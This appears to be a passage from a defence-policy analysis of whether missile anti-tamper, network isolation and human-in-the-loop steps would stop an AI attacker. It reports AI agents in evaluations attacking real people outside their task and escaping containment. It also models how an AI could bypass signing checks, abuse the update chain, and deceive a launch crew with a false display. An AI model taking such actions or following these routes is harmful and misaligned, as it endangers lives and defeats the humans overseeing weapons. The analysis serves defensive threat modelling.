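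AISI reported an incident of its own in August. It had given agents internet access for a cyber evaluation, to match the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, and by the start of October it was able to resume most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

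These incidents are evidence against one objection to the range results, that AI agents can only beat networks built for them to beat. They also show that an AI might attack a system no one ordered it to attack. But none of the incidents involved a weapon. They also happened in cyber evaluations, where the agents' task was already to attack, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent doing office work would break into systems.

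Attacks by criminals and states look less novel so far. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in Britain from September 2026, but the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. They should still worry weapon owners, because the Pentagon's testers also got into weapons through familiar weaknesses such as default passwords.

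### The case that anti-tamper matters little

The argument against relying on anti-tamper is that it protects an object, and an AI on a network doesn't need to possess the object. The AI can use the weapon's own functions, change its software through updates, or read the design files.

The first claim is mostly right about the program's purpose. According to HigherGov's summary of the 2026 budget request, the main concern is weapons that have left US control in battle or through a sale. But the claim is too broad as a description of the protections. A coating matters only to somebody holding the seeker, while encryption keeps out anyone who lacks the key, including an AI on another continent.

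Whether the AI has easier routes than defeating anti-tamper depends on its aim. If the aim is to stop missiles from launching, control of the launcher may be enough, and anti-tamper is nearly irrelevant. If the aim is to learn the seeker's secret, the AI has an easier route only if it can reach the source code or a key. The case for easier routes is weakest when the aim is to make the missile do something its approved software forbids, because the AI then has to get past the signature checks or get its own code signed.

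The argument also assumes that these network routes are open. A foreign state may find a contractor's well-guarded network harder to get into than a missile it has bought, and it can choose the missile. An AI without human helpers has only the network routes, so good cyber defence would do more to stop it than to stop the state.

### The case that it still helps

The opposing argument is that anti-tamper would limit a capable AI because the AI can't copy a key out of protected hardware, learn from code it can't read, or install altered software that fails a check.

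The argument about keys is sound as far as copying goes, but an intruder may be able to use a key without copying it, as the launcher example shows. A flaw in the chip may also be reachable through software, as Starbleed might be on some products. An AI that can test thousands of variations a day is well suited to finding such flaws, if the device lets it keep trying.

Obfuscation protects code less than it used to, because an AI can now solve small examples in a couple of minutes. A missile that relies on it may only delay the AI briefly. An AI can't start analysing encrypted code without the key, so encryption still protects a missile that never exposes its decrypted software. Neither method helps if the source code is on a network the AI has entered.

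Checks for altered software are probably the most useful protection against an AI with network access, although they fail if the AI can influence what the owner signs. They belong as much to cybersecurity as to anti-tamper, so counting them as anti-tamper makes it look more effective against such an AI. Without them, anti-tamper consists mainly of encryption and protected keys, which keep secrets well but limit the AI's control of the weapon only indirectly.

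### Isolated networks

Many weapons are not connected to any other equipment for most of their service life. An AI cannot reach a missile in a storage crate until somebody connects the missile to a tester or a launcher.

Besides keeping the AI out, isolation takes away feedback. In AISI's tests, a model could run a command, read the result and try something else, and Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the 100-million-token limit. Suppose an AI could reach a missile only through a maintenance laptop that connects once a month. If it had to see the result of each step before taking the next, an attack as long as The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, would take 32 months.

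The AI could instead put the whole attack into one program, but that program would have to work the first time on a system the AI had never seen. Human attackers prepare for this by practising on a copy. Anti-tamper makes a working copy hard to get, because the missile's software is unreadable and won't run on other hardware. This is perhaps the best reason to think anti-tamper would hinder a network attacker, though nobody has published a test of it.

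Isolation has limits too. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them, although escaping a software boundary is much easier than reaching a computer with no network connection. Haigh advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, fix or monitor them. The Army can't always do that, because a launcher that gets target data from a distant radar is useless without the connection.

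### Unusual hardware

Weapons often run on processors and data links that few people outside the defence industry have seen, so an AI that knows ordinary company networks well might not understand them.

The evidence on this is thin and has changed quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range, but AISI noted that it had got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result was little evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment. A newer version of the model completed the range by May. But industrial control systems are much better documented than a missile's internal data link, so an AI might have to work out how the link operates by sending messages and watching what happens. A mistake could crash the system and alert the crew.

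The hardware's unfamiliarity protects the missile only while its manuals stay private. A contractor's network probably holds the interface documents, and an AI that read them would know the launcher's messages as well as its designers do. Stealing these documents could therefore make a later attack on the launcher much easier, even without the seeker's source code.

### Steps that need a person

A person may have to load the missile, turn a key or confirm a target. If the step is physical and no software can bypass it, an AI has to persuade somebody to do it.

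Persuading people is already a normal part of hacking. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that phishing, in which attackers trick people with false messages, was one of four routes that together accounted for 88 percent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report. A launch crew follows stricter procedures than an office worker opening email, but an AI that controls the launcher's display could show the crew a hostile aircraft where there is an airliner. The crew would then consent in good faith and satisfy every safeguard that depends on consent. A second source of information, such as a voice call to another unit, would protect against this better than a second person looking at the same screen.

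### Differences between missiles

Two missiles of the same type may have different software versions, settings and keys. An attack that works on one may fail on the other, and human attackers have had to spend scarce expert time adapting it.

AI makes differences in settings and software versions much less of an obstacle. Suppose one expert needs a week to adapt an attack to each missile. Adapting it to 1,000 missiles would take about 19 years. If an AI needed five hours per missile and an attacker ran 100 copies at once, the same work would take 50 hours.

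Different keys are a stronger defense, because the AI has to obtain each one separately, however good it is at adapting code. But they don't protect against an attack through the update chain, which the Army builds to deliver working software to every missile, whatever its version or key. An AI that could get its own code signed could use the chain to reach every missile too.
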